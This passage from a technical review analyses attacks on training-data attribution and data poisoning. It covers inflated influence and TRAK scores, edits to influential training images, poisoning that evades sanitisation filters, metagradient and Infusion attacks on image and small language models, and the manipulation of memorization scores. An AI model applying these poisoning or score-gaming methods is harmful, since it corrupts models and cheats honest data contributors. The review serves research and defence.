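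Influence functions need only a strict local minimum, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a common misconception that they apply only to convex losses. A local version of the O(1/n) argument should hold under the same condition if the developer's next model stays near the old one. This is more plausible if the developer continues training from the previous weights than if it restarts from random weights.

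But networks rarely reach a strict local minimum, and people usually compute the scores at the final parameters instead, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes. The training gradients then don't sum to zero. With n = 50,000, the remaining gradient, which has nothing to do with the altered example, can easily be larger than the 2B/n that the example contributes. Further training may move every contributor's score by more than the attack does.

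The size of the remaining gradient varies widely between networks. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) found that gradient norms fell during training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all for the same architecture on ImageNet or for the language model GPT-2. The assumption that training reaches a minimum is therefore less unrealistic for some of the small networks in attribution experiments than for larger ones.

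The assumption of a bounded inverse Hessian fails in a different way. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), deep networks have degenerate loss landscapes, whose Hessians have no inverse. In a direction that is otherwise flat, a single example can supply all the curvature, so altering it can change the inverse drastically. The paper proposes avoiding the inverse and estimating scores from how losses vary together among parameter settings near the trained ones. Where the Hessian does have an inverse, these scores approach those of the ordinary influence function as the dataset grows. The O(1/n) theorem does not automatically extend to this method.

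Most developers would keep the inverse and change the matrix. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the usual version,

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and the I inside the brackets is the identity matrix. The norm of the inverse is then at most 1/λ for any positive λ. The assumption now holds by construction, even for a network that is nowhere near a minimum.

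Whether the resulting bound is useful depends on λ and n. One example contributes at most c/n to G, for some constant c. With c = 1, n = 50,000 and λ = 0.01, that maximum is 500 times smaller than the damping, so altering the example barely affects the inverse. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the contribution can be 20 times larger than the damping, and the bound is almost uninformative. The problem is milder for TRAK, because ΦᵀΦ usually has a stable inverse if there are many more examples than entries in each projected gradient.

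However, damping controls only the matrix, and retraining can still move the parameters. The theorem compares one minimum with a nearby one and has no term for variation between training runs.

A network may also learn to classify the altered example, since a flexible network can often fit a few unusual images without changing its other predictions much. Once the network has memorised the altered image, the factor 1 − pᵢ in TRAK approaches zero. TRAK's averaging helps the attacker here if some of the averaged models were trained on subsets without the image, because those models could not memorise it and may still give its label a low probability.

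The attacks could still succeed on networks. The theorem only gives conditions under which an attacker can safely ignore the other contributors. Random changes in their scores help the attacker on some test points and hurt on others, so an attack can still raise the average share, though by how much has to be measured.

### Results in five settings

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on five combinations of data, model and attribution method. Digits is a small dataset of low-resolution handwritten digits, and NanoGPT is a compact implementation of a GPT-type language model. The last two columns show the provider's share after the attack as a percentage of its share with unaltered data, so 100% would mean the attack had no effect.

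| Data | Model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | Influence function | 456% | 644% |
| Digits | Multilayer perceptron | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| Text | NanoGPT | TRAK | not tested | 263% |

The abstract describes these figures as the amounts by which the attacks inflate compensation, which overstates the increases. A provider whose share rises to 185% of its original value earns 85% more. In the first row, dividing the two shares printed for the Shadow Attack gives 487%, which doesn't match the printed percentage, so either that percentage or one of the shares is wrong. Either way, this is the highest result for that attack.

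The gains are large in relative terms, but most of the payments still go to other contributors. If the provider starts with a 1% share, the strongest attack raises it to about 6.4% and the weakest to just under 2%. The extra money comes from the other contributors because the number of places is fixed.

#### From logistic regression to a convolutional network

The two MNIST rows are the closest available test of convexity's effect. Replacing logistic regression with a convolutional network lowers the Shadow Attack's result from 456% to 417%, a fall of 9% (or 14% if the correct starting figure is 487%), and the Outlier Attack's from 644% to 596%, a fall of 7%. A provider who developed either attack on logistic regression would therefore have had a roughly accurate idea of how well it would work on the network.

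The attribution method also changes between these rows, from influence functions to TRAK, so the small difference could be the net result of two larger effects that offset each other. For example, the network might be harder to attack and TRAK easier. Scoring the logistic regression with TRAK would settle this and take little computation. The current comparison shows only that a small network with TRAK offers hardly more protection than a convex model with exact influence scores.

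Training on the altered images does not seem to defeat the Outlier Attack in every network. Small convolutional networks usually fit MNIST almost perfectly, which should lower the scores of images that were hard at first, yet Wang and colleagues' attack still raised the share almost sixfold. Comparing 1 − pᵢ for the altered images before and after retraining would test this directly.

#### The fall on CIFAR-10

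Results drop much further between the convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Shadow Attack falls from 417% to 217%, and the Outlier Attack from 596% to 185%. Both settings use TRAK for attribution, but they differ in both dataset and architecture.

Random noise alone can produce part of the remaining gain on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues added it to the provider's images, the provider's share rose from 0.0095 to 0.0125, or 132% of the original. Noisy images are mildly unusual, which may be enough to raise their scores. Comparing the attacks with noise therefore gives a better measure of what their optimisation achieves. The Shadow Attack's share is about 65% higher than the share with noise, and the Outlier Attack's is about 40% higher. Noise would have produced more than a third of the Outlier Attack's apparent gain.

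A comparison between datasets should apply the same correction to each. Noise might have a large effect on MNIST because most pixels are black and any speckle is unusual, or a small effect because the digits are easy to classify.

The permitted size of the changes could also matter. Researchers who study adversarial examples commonly allow each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, where people notice smaller changes. If an attack follows this custom, a lower success rate on CIFAR-10 might reflect the tighter limit more than any property of the network.

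Memorisation is another possible cause. It fits the Outlier Attack losing more than the Shadow Attack, because the Outlier Attack relies entirely on the example staying hard, while the Shadow Attack can also make an example resemble the test images. But the convolutional network on MNIST could probably memorise too, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

Two further experiments would separate most of these causes. One would train a convex classifier on frozen CIFAR-10 features and the other a ResNet-18 on MNIST, both scored with TRAK and attacked with the same limits. If the convex classifier on CIFAR-10 were just as hard to attack, the data would be responsible. The attacker would still have to search for its pixel changes through the frozen network, so only the training problem would be convex.

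#### Digits and text

The Digits row changes the data, the model and the attribution method at once, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them. It does show that the attacks also work on Data Shapley, which doesn't use gradients and falls outside the O(1/n) theorem for influence scores. The Outlier Attack nearly doubled the provider's share, even though Ghorbani and Zou found that outliers and corrupted examples tend to get low Data Shapley values. The payment rule may be one reason, since an outlier with a low overall value may still be among the most helpful examples for a few test points.

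On MNIST, the Outlier Attack does better than the Shadow Attack by a factor of about 1.4, both for logistic regression and for the convolutional network. The Shadow Attack does better for the networks trained on Digits and CIFAR-10. For a provider choosing between the attacks, the dataset may therefore matter more than whether the model is convex.

With NanoGPT, the Outlier Attack raised the share to 263%, a better result than on CIFAR-10. Words can't be changed by a small percentage as pixels can, so the provider has to replace whole words or characters, and a gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement would help. This is probably why Wang and colleagues ran the Shadow Attack only on images. It is also less clear what keeping the label means for text. A language model learns to predict each next token, so altering the text alters the targets as well as the inputs, and a reader has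 to judge whether the result is still a fair version of the original.

NanoGPT is tiny by current standards, and the experiment does not show how the attack scales. In a large model with a huge training set, one provider's changes would move the other scores less, which helps the attacker, but the scores may also be much noisier, which makes the attack harder.

### How non-convex is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10?

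If non-convexity caused the drop on CIFAR-10, training there should look very different from training a convex model. Tran and colleagues tested this for the same architecture and dataset. A convex function always lies on or above its tangents, so at each training step they took the tangent at the current parameters and compared its value at the previous parameters with the actual loss there. If the loss is below the tangent, the function cannot be convex. This never happened in logistic regression, as the theory requires.

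For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average measurements were consistent with convexity throughout training. The same was true of GPT-2, while BERT alternated between convex and non-convex stretches. On ImageNet, the same ResNet-18 architecture was non-convex on average throughout, so the data strongly affected the shape of the loss.

Neighbouring steps show only the local shape. Tran and colleagues also took the final parameters θ* of an earlier run and computed

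Σ ∇R(θₜ)ᵀ(θₜ − θ*) / Σ [R(θₜ) − R(θ*)],

where θₜ are the parameters at step t. For a convex loss this ratio is at least 1. On CIFAR-10 it met that standard with the AdamW optimiser and stayed above 0.5 with momentum SGD, a plainer method. BERT's ratio was below 1 but above 0.1. GPT-2's was negative, despite its convex appearance from one step to the next.

By these measures, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is thus close to convex along the training path, yet both attacks gained less on it than on the other networks. This is evidence against the simple explanation that non-convexity protects the scores. A subtler version of that explanation remains possible, because the measurements cover only the optimiser's path. They do not test whether the Hessian has flat directions or whether the network memorises altered images, either of which could affect the attacks.

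### Removing the reward for large gradients

A developer could remove the Outlier Attack's main advantage by ignoring gradient length. Following earlier work, Sindlinger and colleagues do this in their tests on language models so that a few outliers with very large gradients do not dominate the scores. They adjust the gradients for curvature and scale each to length 1, which makes the score a cosine similarity.

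In logistic regression, the gradient of a training example is −y σ(−m) x. Because σ(−m) is a positive number, it cancels when the gradient is scaled to length 1, so the provider gains nothing through that factor by making the example harder for the model. The provider can still change the direction of x, but a small change to x turns it only slightly unless the curvature adjustment magnifies that change.

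This protection is weaker for a neural network. Adversarial changes that look small in the image can cause large changes in the hidden layers, and so change the gradient's direction as well as its length. A provider using the Shadow Attack could also target cosine similarity directly by substituting it for the dot product in the attack's objective. Sindlinger and colleagues normalise the gradients to find relevant text, but apparently no one has published a test of how well this resists either attack.

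Normalisation also disadvantages honest contributors. An example that the model already fits perfectly has almost no effect on training, but after normalisation its score can be as high as that of an example that taught the model a great deal. Payments based on such scores depend more on an example's resemblance to the test point than on its contribution to the model.

Averaging over several training runs hampers a dishonest trainer but does not protect against a dishonest contributor, whose altered examples enter the training data of every run. Averaging removes the random differences between runs but keeps the effects that the altered data have on all of them. It may even help the contributor, since random variation is one of the things that make an attack on a network unreliable.

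Defences aimed at adversarial noise may also miss simpler manipulation. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project advised by Jiaqi Ma, one of Wang's co-authors, studied models that generate symbolic music (notes instead of sound). The project designed changes by hand, using musical structures such as chords, motifs and arpeggios instead of an optimiser, and reports that such simple strategies can produce effective adversarial examples. Music with a changed chord is still legitimate music, so a developer could not reject it as corrupted data.

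## Editing influential training examples to change predictions

The contributors in the previous section altered their data to earn more. An attacker can use much the same calculations to make a model give a particular wrong answer. Influence scores identify the training examples that most affect that answer, and the derivative of an example's score with respect to its input gives the direction in which to change that input.

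In 2017, editing influential training examples changed predictions almost every time on a convex classifier with frozen features. On networks with all layers trained, the effect ranges from substantial for small image classifiers to almost zero for a small language model.

### The effect of changing one input

Suppose the attacker replaces the training example z = (x, y) with z_δ = (x + δ, y), which has a slightly different input and the same label. Koh and Liang treat this as moving weight from z to z_δ. Moving a small weight ε changes the parameters at the rate

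dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ [∇L(z_δ, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)],

and a full replacement corresponds to ε = 1/n. The formula applies to edits of any size, including discrete ones such as a changed word. If the input is continuous and δ is small, the difference in brackets is roughly ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂) δ, where ∇ₓ is the derivative with respect to the input. The predicted change in test loss is then

−(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)] δ.

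The factors in front of δ multiply out to a list with one number per pixel. To raise the test loss, the attacker brightens or darkens each pixel according to the sign of its number.

In the four-number model, changing the value 10 to 11 changes its gradient from −6 to −7, so the formula predicts that θ will rise by 1/4. This is exactly right, since the new mean is 4.25. Replacing a value, unlike removing one, doesn't change this model's curvature. The formula predicts that the loss on the test value 2 will rise by 0.5, and it rises by 0.53.

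In logistic regression, replacing a training example changes the curvature slightly, so the estimate is approximate. The formula also needs the same conditions as an ordinary influence score.

### Dogs against fish

Koh and Liang tested the idea on photographs of dogs and fish, with 900 training images of each. They used the Inception network with all but its top layer frozen, and the classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. They then tried to flip each of these 591 predictions separately by editing training images. Each attack ran for 100 rounds. In each round, they adjusted the pixels slightly to raise the test loss, cut back any change that exceeded the limit, and retrained the top layer.

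| Training images edited, out of 1,800 | Test images flipped, out of 591 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% (335 images) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one |

These success rates are for attacks on one test image at a time, each with its own edited training set. But Koh and Liang also targeted 30 photographs of the same dog together, and flipped the predictions for 16 of them by editing one training image. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the classifier was less sure of it than of any other training image. Such ambiguous images have large gradients and therefore a lot of influence.

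The edits were invisible because Koh and Liang required each edited image to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would therefore have undone the attack. A contributor would have to supply images with finer precision or make slightly larger changes.

Such tiny edits work because the frozen network magnifies them. An edit moved an image by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in Inception's features. So the attack works partly because of the deep network, even though the training problem is convex, and the attacker has to differentiate through the whole network to find the edits. A developer who inspected the features instead of the pixels might notice the edits.

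The small training set also made the attack easier. The classifier has 2,048 input features and only 1,800 training images, so the images hardly vary in some directions. Koh and Liang observed that the attack moved the edited image in these directions, where few other images constrain the classifier, and the classifier overfitted to it. They expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

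Freezing the features also makes the attacker's task easier because the edited image's features stay as the attacker set them while the top layer retrains. If the lower layers also trained, they could learn to treat the edited image differently, and the magnified change might shrink.

### Getting poisoned data past filters

Attackers can also add harmful training examples to raise a model's error on a whole test set, which is called indiscriminate poisoning. This is harder than flipping one chosen prediction because the same poisoned data has to affect many test points.

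In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked a linear support vector machine by adding new points amounting to 3% of the clean training data. Before training, a filter discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class. The paper tested five filters, including ones that looked for points far from the centre of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or with a high training loss. Earlier attacks failed against these filters, but the new ones raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever filter the defender chose.

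One trick Koh and colleagues used was to put the poisoned points close together so that none looked isolated. This barely limits the attacker. Koh and colleagues prove that if many poisoned points can lead a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression to certain parameters, then copies of two distinct points, one per class, can lead it to the same parameters. The theorem assumes that the permitted inputs for each class form a fixed convex set.

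The proof also depends on the loss being convex. With a strictly convex loss, training ends at given parameters exactly when the gradients at those parameters sum to zero. The poisoned points therefore affect where training ends only through their total gradient, and copies of two points can supply the same total. In a network, parameters where the gradients sum to zero are a stationary point, but training may never reach it.

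Koh and colleagues compared three ways of finding the points. Their influence attack moves the points step by step using the formula above. On Enron it took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, and it sometimes got stuck at poor solutions even though the classifier's loss was convex. The other two attacks start from "decoy" parameters, which have high test error but fit the training data reasonably well. The KKT attack, named after a standard set of optimality conditions, solves for points that make the gradient zero at the decoy parameters. It reached 17% error in 27 seconds. The min-max attack repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss under the current parameters, choosing only from points that the decoy parameters fit well. It reached 23% error in 28 minutes. Researchers later tried using decoy parameters to attack networks.

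### Datasets that resist poisoning

With 3% poisoned data, the influence attack raised the error from 3% to 23% on Enron and from 1% to 8% on the dog and fish features, but hardly raised it on MNIST images of ones and sevens.

To find the reason, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four attacks on linear models without filters, again with 3% poisoned data, in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but results varied enormously between datasets. The table gives the best attack on logistic regression for each dataset.

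| Dataset | Error before | Points of error added | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 2.2% | 1.8 | 6.13 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.6% | 2.3 | 6.28 | 0.27 |
| Adult | 20.1% | 2.5 | 4.62 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 5.1% | 5.8 | 4.31 | 0.16 |
| Dogs or fish | 1.7% | 6.8 | 5.03 | 0.09 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.3% | 33.0 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| Enron | 2.5% | 33.1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

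The last two columns come from the scores wᵀx, where w is the weight vector of a classifier trained on clean data. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of scores within a class. The permitted range is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that a valid poisoned input could have. A valid MNIST input, for example, has every pixel between 0 and 1.

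Suya and colleagues derive a bound that explains why these quantities matter. If h is the clean classifier, L(h) its average loss on clean data and ε the share of poisoned data, then

error after poisoning ≤ L(h) + ε · ℓ(permitted range),

where ℓ(r) is the loss on a point that lies a distance r on the wrong side of the boundary. Training picks the classifier with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its combined loss can't exceed that of h. If the classes are far apart, h has a low loss on the clean data. If the permitted range is narrow, no poisoned point can have a very high loss under h. With the hinge loss of a support vector machine and a range of 9, for instance, the loss on any poisoned point is at most 10, so 3% of such points add at most 0.3 to the bound.

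This argument requires training to find the lowest combined loss. Convexity guarantees that for a linear model, but nothing guarantees it for a network.

Ranking the datasets by separation relative to the permitted range gives almost the right order. Separation relative to spread works less well, since it would make the dog and fish data safer than Adult. The evidence is mostly correlational and comes from seven datasets, of which three are pairs of MNIST digits and two are versions of Enron. For these figures, Suya and colleagues used only test points that the clean classifier got right, which matters mainly for Adult. In one test that was more direct, they let the attacker use pixel values up to 3 instead of 1 on the ones and sevens and kept everything else unchanged. The added error doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 points.

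A low error before poisoning does not protect a model. Suya and colleagues made the filtered version of Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. This cut the error before poisoning to 0.3%, but the attack did as much damage as it did on the unfiltered version.

Average error can also hide how vulnerable individual predictions are. On the dog and fish data, 54 poisoned points raised the error by 6.8 percentage points, or about 41 of 600 test images. Koh and Liang could flip the predictions for more than half of their chosen test images, each by invisibly editing a single training image.

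Results on frozen features depend on which network produced them. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from LeNet and from a ResNet18 saved at several stages in training. The attacks added less error when the features were better, and the correlation between added error and each of the two ratios was −0.98. An attack that succeeds on one set of frozen features may therefore do much less harm on another, even though training the classifier is a convex problem in both cases.

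### Poisoning networks trained in full

Early results suggested that networks are much harder to poison than convex models. Suya and colleagues quote experiments by Lu and colleagues on all ten MNIST digits with 3% poisoned data. Logistic regression's error rose from 7.7% to 30.6%, but a small convolutional network's error rose only from 0.8% to 1.9%.

The attack's weakness explains part of that resistance. With a newer method, Lu and colleagues added 9.6 points of error to the convolutional network on MNIST and 13.7 points to a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The two ratios predict the opposite order, because the ResNet18's features separate the CIFAR-10 classes better than the small network's features separate the digits. Suya and colleagues conclude that the ratios may help compare datasets under similar networks but not under very different ones.

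The newer method, Gradient Cancelling, applies the decoy idea to networks. It first finds a network that performs badly, then looks for poisoned data that makes this network a minimum of the training loss. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, tested it on CIFAR-10 and found that it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They attribute the difference from the method's published figure to their requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values. Suya and colleagues also found that attacks on linear models were stronger when the permitted range of values was wider.

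Engstrom and colleagues' own attack did far more damage under the same restriction. It uses metagradients, which are derivatives of the final result of training with respect to choices made before training, here the pixels and labels of the poisoned images. As in MAGIC, the calculation runs backwards through every training step. Storing all the intermediate networks would take too much memory, so the software keeps a few and repeats parts of the training to recover the rest.

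If the loss is strongly convex, an attacker can skip the replay and get an accurate derivative from an influence-type formula at the minimum. Engstrom and colleagues note that researchers also apply such formulas to networks, where the result isn't guaranteed to be correct.

With standard training procedures, even exact metagradients were often infinite or pointed in unhelpful directions, because small changes in the data led to erratic changes in the result. Engstrom and colleagues therefore made training smoother by, among other changes, replacing max pooling with average pooling, moving the normalisation layers in front of the activations and scaling down the network's final outputs.

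They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. At every step of the attack they trained a new network from random starting weights with the data in a new order, so the drop in accuracy did not depend on one particular random seed.

An attacker can't choose how the victim trains, so Engstrom and colleagues also used the poisoned images to train a network without the smoothing changes. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop of 10.2 points is about 70% of the drop on the smoothed network.

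These edits were substantial, however, because the attacker could turn an image into any valid picture and change its label too. Engstrom and colleagues also edited the first 1,000 examples in a shuffled dataset rather than selecting influential ones. The experiment shows that full training doesn't protect a network from poisoning, but it doesn't test whether a few subtle edits are enough.

### Subtle edits to CIFAR-10 images

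In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested subtle edits directly. They used Koh and Liang's formula for the effect of changing a training input, but replaced the Hessian with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which they approximated layer by layer to make the computation manageable.

They trained a small ResNet for ten epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each attack, they picked a test image and a target class, such as a photograph of a car that they wanted the network to classify as a ship. They ranked the training images by influence on the target class's probability and selected the 100 whose removal should raise that probability most. They edited the pixels of those 100 images, 0.2% of the training set, in the direction given by the formula. Finally, they restored the network from the end of the ninth epoch and repeated the tenth with the edited images.

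The network therefore saw clean images for nine tenths of its training. The effect generally became smaller when Rosser and colleagues restarted training from earlier points, including from scratch. This is expected because repeating only the last epoch keeps the network near its existing solution, where influence scores are more accurate. A contributor whose edited images are in the data from the first epoch should expect a weaker effect than the one reported below.

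#### Raised probabilities and flipped predictions

Rosser and colleagues ran 2,000 trials, pairing each of 200 test images with each of the ten classes as the target. The success rate depends heavily on the goal.

| Outcome | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target class became more probable | 2,000 of 2,000 | 100% |
| Target class was the top prediction before the attack | 200 of 2,000 | 10% |
| Target class was the top prediction after the attack | 747 of 2,000 | 37% |
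| Target class became the top prediction, where it was not already | 547 of 1,800 | 30% |

The starting rate is 10% because every class was used as the target for each image, including the class the network already predicted. The attack could not flip the prediction in those 200 trials, but it succeeded in 30% of the other 1,800. It never made the network stop predicting a target class. The target was the image's true class in 200 trials, mostly the same ones in which the network already predicted the target, so raising the target's probability there usually made the network more confident in the right answer.

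The probability of the target class rose by an average of 23 percentage points, but the effect varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The average change in log-odds was 5.14, which multiplies the odds by about 170. If the network initially gives the target class a probability of 1%, a change of that size raises it to about 63% and makes it the predicted class. If the initial probability is 0.01%, the same change raises it only to about 1.7%, which still counts as a raised probability but wouldn't fool anyone who relies on the predicted class.

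The 30% isn't directly comparable to Koh and Liang's result, in which ten edited images flipped all but one prediction. Koh and Liang had only two classes, so any error counted as success, whereas here the attacker had to produce one particular class out of ten. They also edited a larger share of the training data, 0.6% against 0.2%. We therefore can't tell from these two experiments how much of the difference is due to convexity. Running Infusion on a linear classifier with frozen CIFAR-10 features, with the same targets and number of edits, would give a fairer comparison.

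#### Does the choice of edits matter?

Random noise with the same maximum size as the edits had almost no effect, and editing the images selected by influence worked much better than editing random ones. These comparisons indicate that the influence calculations helped the attacker, even though influence scores are often poor predictors of how removing training data changes a network.

Rosser and colleagues also tried replacing training images with copies of the test image labelled as the target class. Infusion had a clearly larger effect than one such copy but a smaller effect than replacing all 100 selected images with copies, although it came close in some trials. An auditor could easily find the copies by searching for the test image with a wrong label, whereas the images edited by Infusion keep their labels and look normal.

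### Transfer between two architectures

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network would have to compute the edits on a substitute network. Rosser and colleagues tested this with the small ResNet and a simple convolutional network (CNN), which they also trained with a different optimiser. They tried every combination of true class and target class with three test images each, for 300 experiments in all.

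Edits computed on one network sometimes worked on the other, but the effect was weak. Edits from the CNN generally worked better on the ResNet than the other way round, and edits transferred far better for some pairs of classes than for others. In many pairs, the target's probability rose by 0.2 to 0.5 on the other network, compared with at most 0.1 for random noise.

Those figures make the attack look somewhat stronger than it typically is, because Rosser and colleagues report the best result among three test images for each pair of classes. An attacker usually targets one particular image and would more often get a typical result than the best of three. The comparison also concerns probabilities, so it doesn't show how often the other network's predicted class changes. The abstract's statement that Infusion "transfers across architectures" is accurate only in the sense that transfer is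 possible.

This problem hardly arises for a convex model on known frozen features, because an attacker with a good copy of the data and settings can train nearly the same classifier as the victim.

### Why a model's existing tendencies matter

Rosser and colleagues also attacked small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their first test used the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They trained a transformer with 4.8 million parameters on 30,000 examples, then edited 100 of them to make the model use the wrong shift. The edits changed the model's internal representation of each letter in ways that no actual text would, so the experiment tested the mechanism and was not a realistic attack.

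In one case, the prompt asked for a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted a shift of 9. The attack raised the probability of a shift of 9 more than that of any other wrong shift, but the model had learned the task well and still gave 16 a high probability.

From these experiments, Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies behaviour that a model has already learned. Shifts that the model gave a higher probability before the attack tended to gain more from it. The correlation between initial probability and the change was 0.36 for a 26-letter alphabet and 0.65 for a 29-letter one, so initial probability accounted for about 13% and 42% of the variation in the change.

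The structure of the task also seemed to matter. With 26 letters, the attack worked better when the difference between the two shifts shared a factor with 26. With 29 letters, no shared factors are possible because 29 is prime, and the attack was less successful overall. Transformers often handle this kind of arithmetic with internal patterns that repeat at regular intervals around the alphabet. Rosser and colleagues suggest that the edits exploit those patterns, so an attack works best when the wrong answer already fits one of them.

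Rosser and colleagues measured changes on a logarithmic scale, where an equal push on every answer would raise the unlikely ones at least as much as the likely ones. The correlations are therefore not an automatic result of how a model turns its outputs into probabilities. The cipher results offer some support for real amplification, although the correlations are moderate and come from one simple task.

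For the CIFAR-10 images, a simpler explanation may be enough. A class that starts at 1% needs a much smaller increase in log-odds to become the top prediction than one that starts at 0.01%, so predictions should flip more often to classes that already had a higher probability. Comparing the log-odds changes of more and less probable classes would show whether the edits also have a larger effect on the more probable ones.

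### Weak effects on a small language model

The most realistic language test used GPT-Neo with 8 million parameters, trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. Rosser and colleagues tried to make the model predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" in place of "bee". They edited 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps, then repeated those steps. They did this for 90 pairs of animals.

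The target animal usually became more likely relative to the original one, and its probability rose more than those of the other eight animals. But it overtook the original animal at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. As with the images, a consistent rise in probability was a poor guide to how often the prediction changed.

This was harder than the image task for several reasons. The influence estimates were less accurate, the edited stories were a smaller share of the data, and the attacker had to replace whole tokens (words or parts of words) instead of adjusting pixels slightly. The edits also didn't directly demonstrate the desired behaviour. When Luo and colleagues rewrote influential fine-tuning examples to explicitly include or avoid refusals, the models' behaviour did change.

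The text edits were also easy to notice. The attack changed about 19 tokens per story, roughly a tenth of the text, and one edited story begins "Once upon a stern there one". Rosser and colleagues suggest that such edits could evade filters because they need not resemble the target behaviour. That may be true of filters for harmful content, but a filter that rejects improbable text would probably catch this story.

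Rosser and colleagues think larger pretrained models may be more vulnerable, because they have already learned many behaviours that an attacker could try to strengthen. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge there is no good evidence that the current attacks would survive a full pretraining run or the fine-tuning that follows.

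## Attacks on memorization scores and on contributions to distributed training

Most of the attacks so far start from the influence function or a close variant, so some of their steps may not work without a convex loss. Two recent attacks start from neither. One raises memorization scores, which compare models trained with and without an example. The other raises the credit one organisation gets when several train a model together. The reasoning behind both attacks doesn't rely on convexity, and the researchers tested them only on deep networks.

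### Scoring examples by memorization

A network can usually classify a typical photograph of a dog without having trained on it. It may get an unusual photograph right only because that photograph was in the training set. The memorization score, which Feldman and Zhang proposed in 2020, measures this difference for a training example zᵢ with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

mem(zᵢ) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with zᵢ] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without zᵢ].

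Here h is the trained classifier, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If 95% of networks trained with an image classify it correctly and 30% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.65. The score is a form of self-influence measured by retraining.

The definition of a memorization score does not involve a gradient, Hessian or minimum. Training a strictly convex model to convergence gives the same result every time, so an example's score is 1 if leaving it out makes the model misclassify it, and otherwise normally 0. Scores between 0 and 1 arise because networks vary between training runs.

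*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers a data market that pays more for examples with high memorization scores. A dishonest seller can alter its images but not their labels. The seller doesn't know exactly how the market computes the scores and needs no accomplice.

Estimating memorization properly takes thousands of trained networks, so researchers often use cheaper proxies. Do and colleagues attack three of them:

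- loss curvature, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels
- a confidence score, which is high if the network was slow to become confident of the correct label during training
- a privacy score, the probability an outsider would give to the example having been in the training set.

### Does accuracy make a model easier to manipulate?

Do and colleagues argue that if a training algorithm is accurate enough, a seller can always find new examples with high memorization scores. To prevent this, they say, the algorithm must either be less accurate or satisfy a formal stability condition. For any two datasets z and z′ that differ in one example, and any set R of outcomes, the condition requires

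Pr[A(z) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(z′) ∈ R] + δ.

This is the definition of differential privacy, a standard guarantee that no single record has much effect on the result. If ε = 0, one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most δ. One such outcome is that the model classifies that example correctly, so no memorization score can exceed δ, whatever the seller submits. This part of the argument holds for both networks and convex models.

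Strict convexity alone doesn't provide this kind of stability. Changing one example may move the parameters only slightly, but a deterministic algorithm produces one result with probability 1 before the change and a different result with probability 1 after it. The developer would have to add random noise. If the loss is strongly convex, the developer can use the bound on how far the parameters can move to calculate how much noise is enough.

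The claim that accuracy makes manipulation possible has weaker support. The proof constructs one particular stable algorithm, which divides the dataset into 1/γ blocks and reveals each with probability δ. If the algorithm reveals at least one block, the number of data points that belong to a revealed block is at least γn for the dataset but zero for fresh data from a continuous population. With ten blocks and δ = 0.01, the algorithm reveals at least one block about 10% of the time.

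The construction proves that some stable algorithm can give misleading answers, but the claim would require every stable algorithm to be inaccurate, which is false. For example, an algorithm can average a million numbers between 0 and 1 and add random noise of about 0.00001. Changing one number moves the average by at most 0.000001, so the result satisfies the condition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The noise is usually much smaller than the sampling error the average already had, so it barely reduces accuracy.

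There are better reasons to expect stability to reduce accuracy on some data. Do and colleagues cite Feldman, who linked low error to memorization when data contain many rare cases. If only one training photograph shows a rare breed, an algorithm whose results never depend on any one photograph can't learn that breed. The amount of accuracy lost to stability therefore depends on the data.

### The pseudoinverse attack

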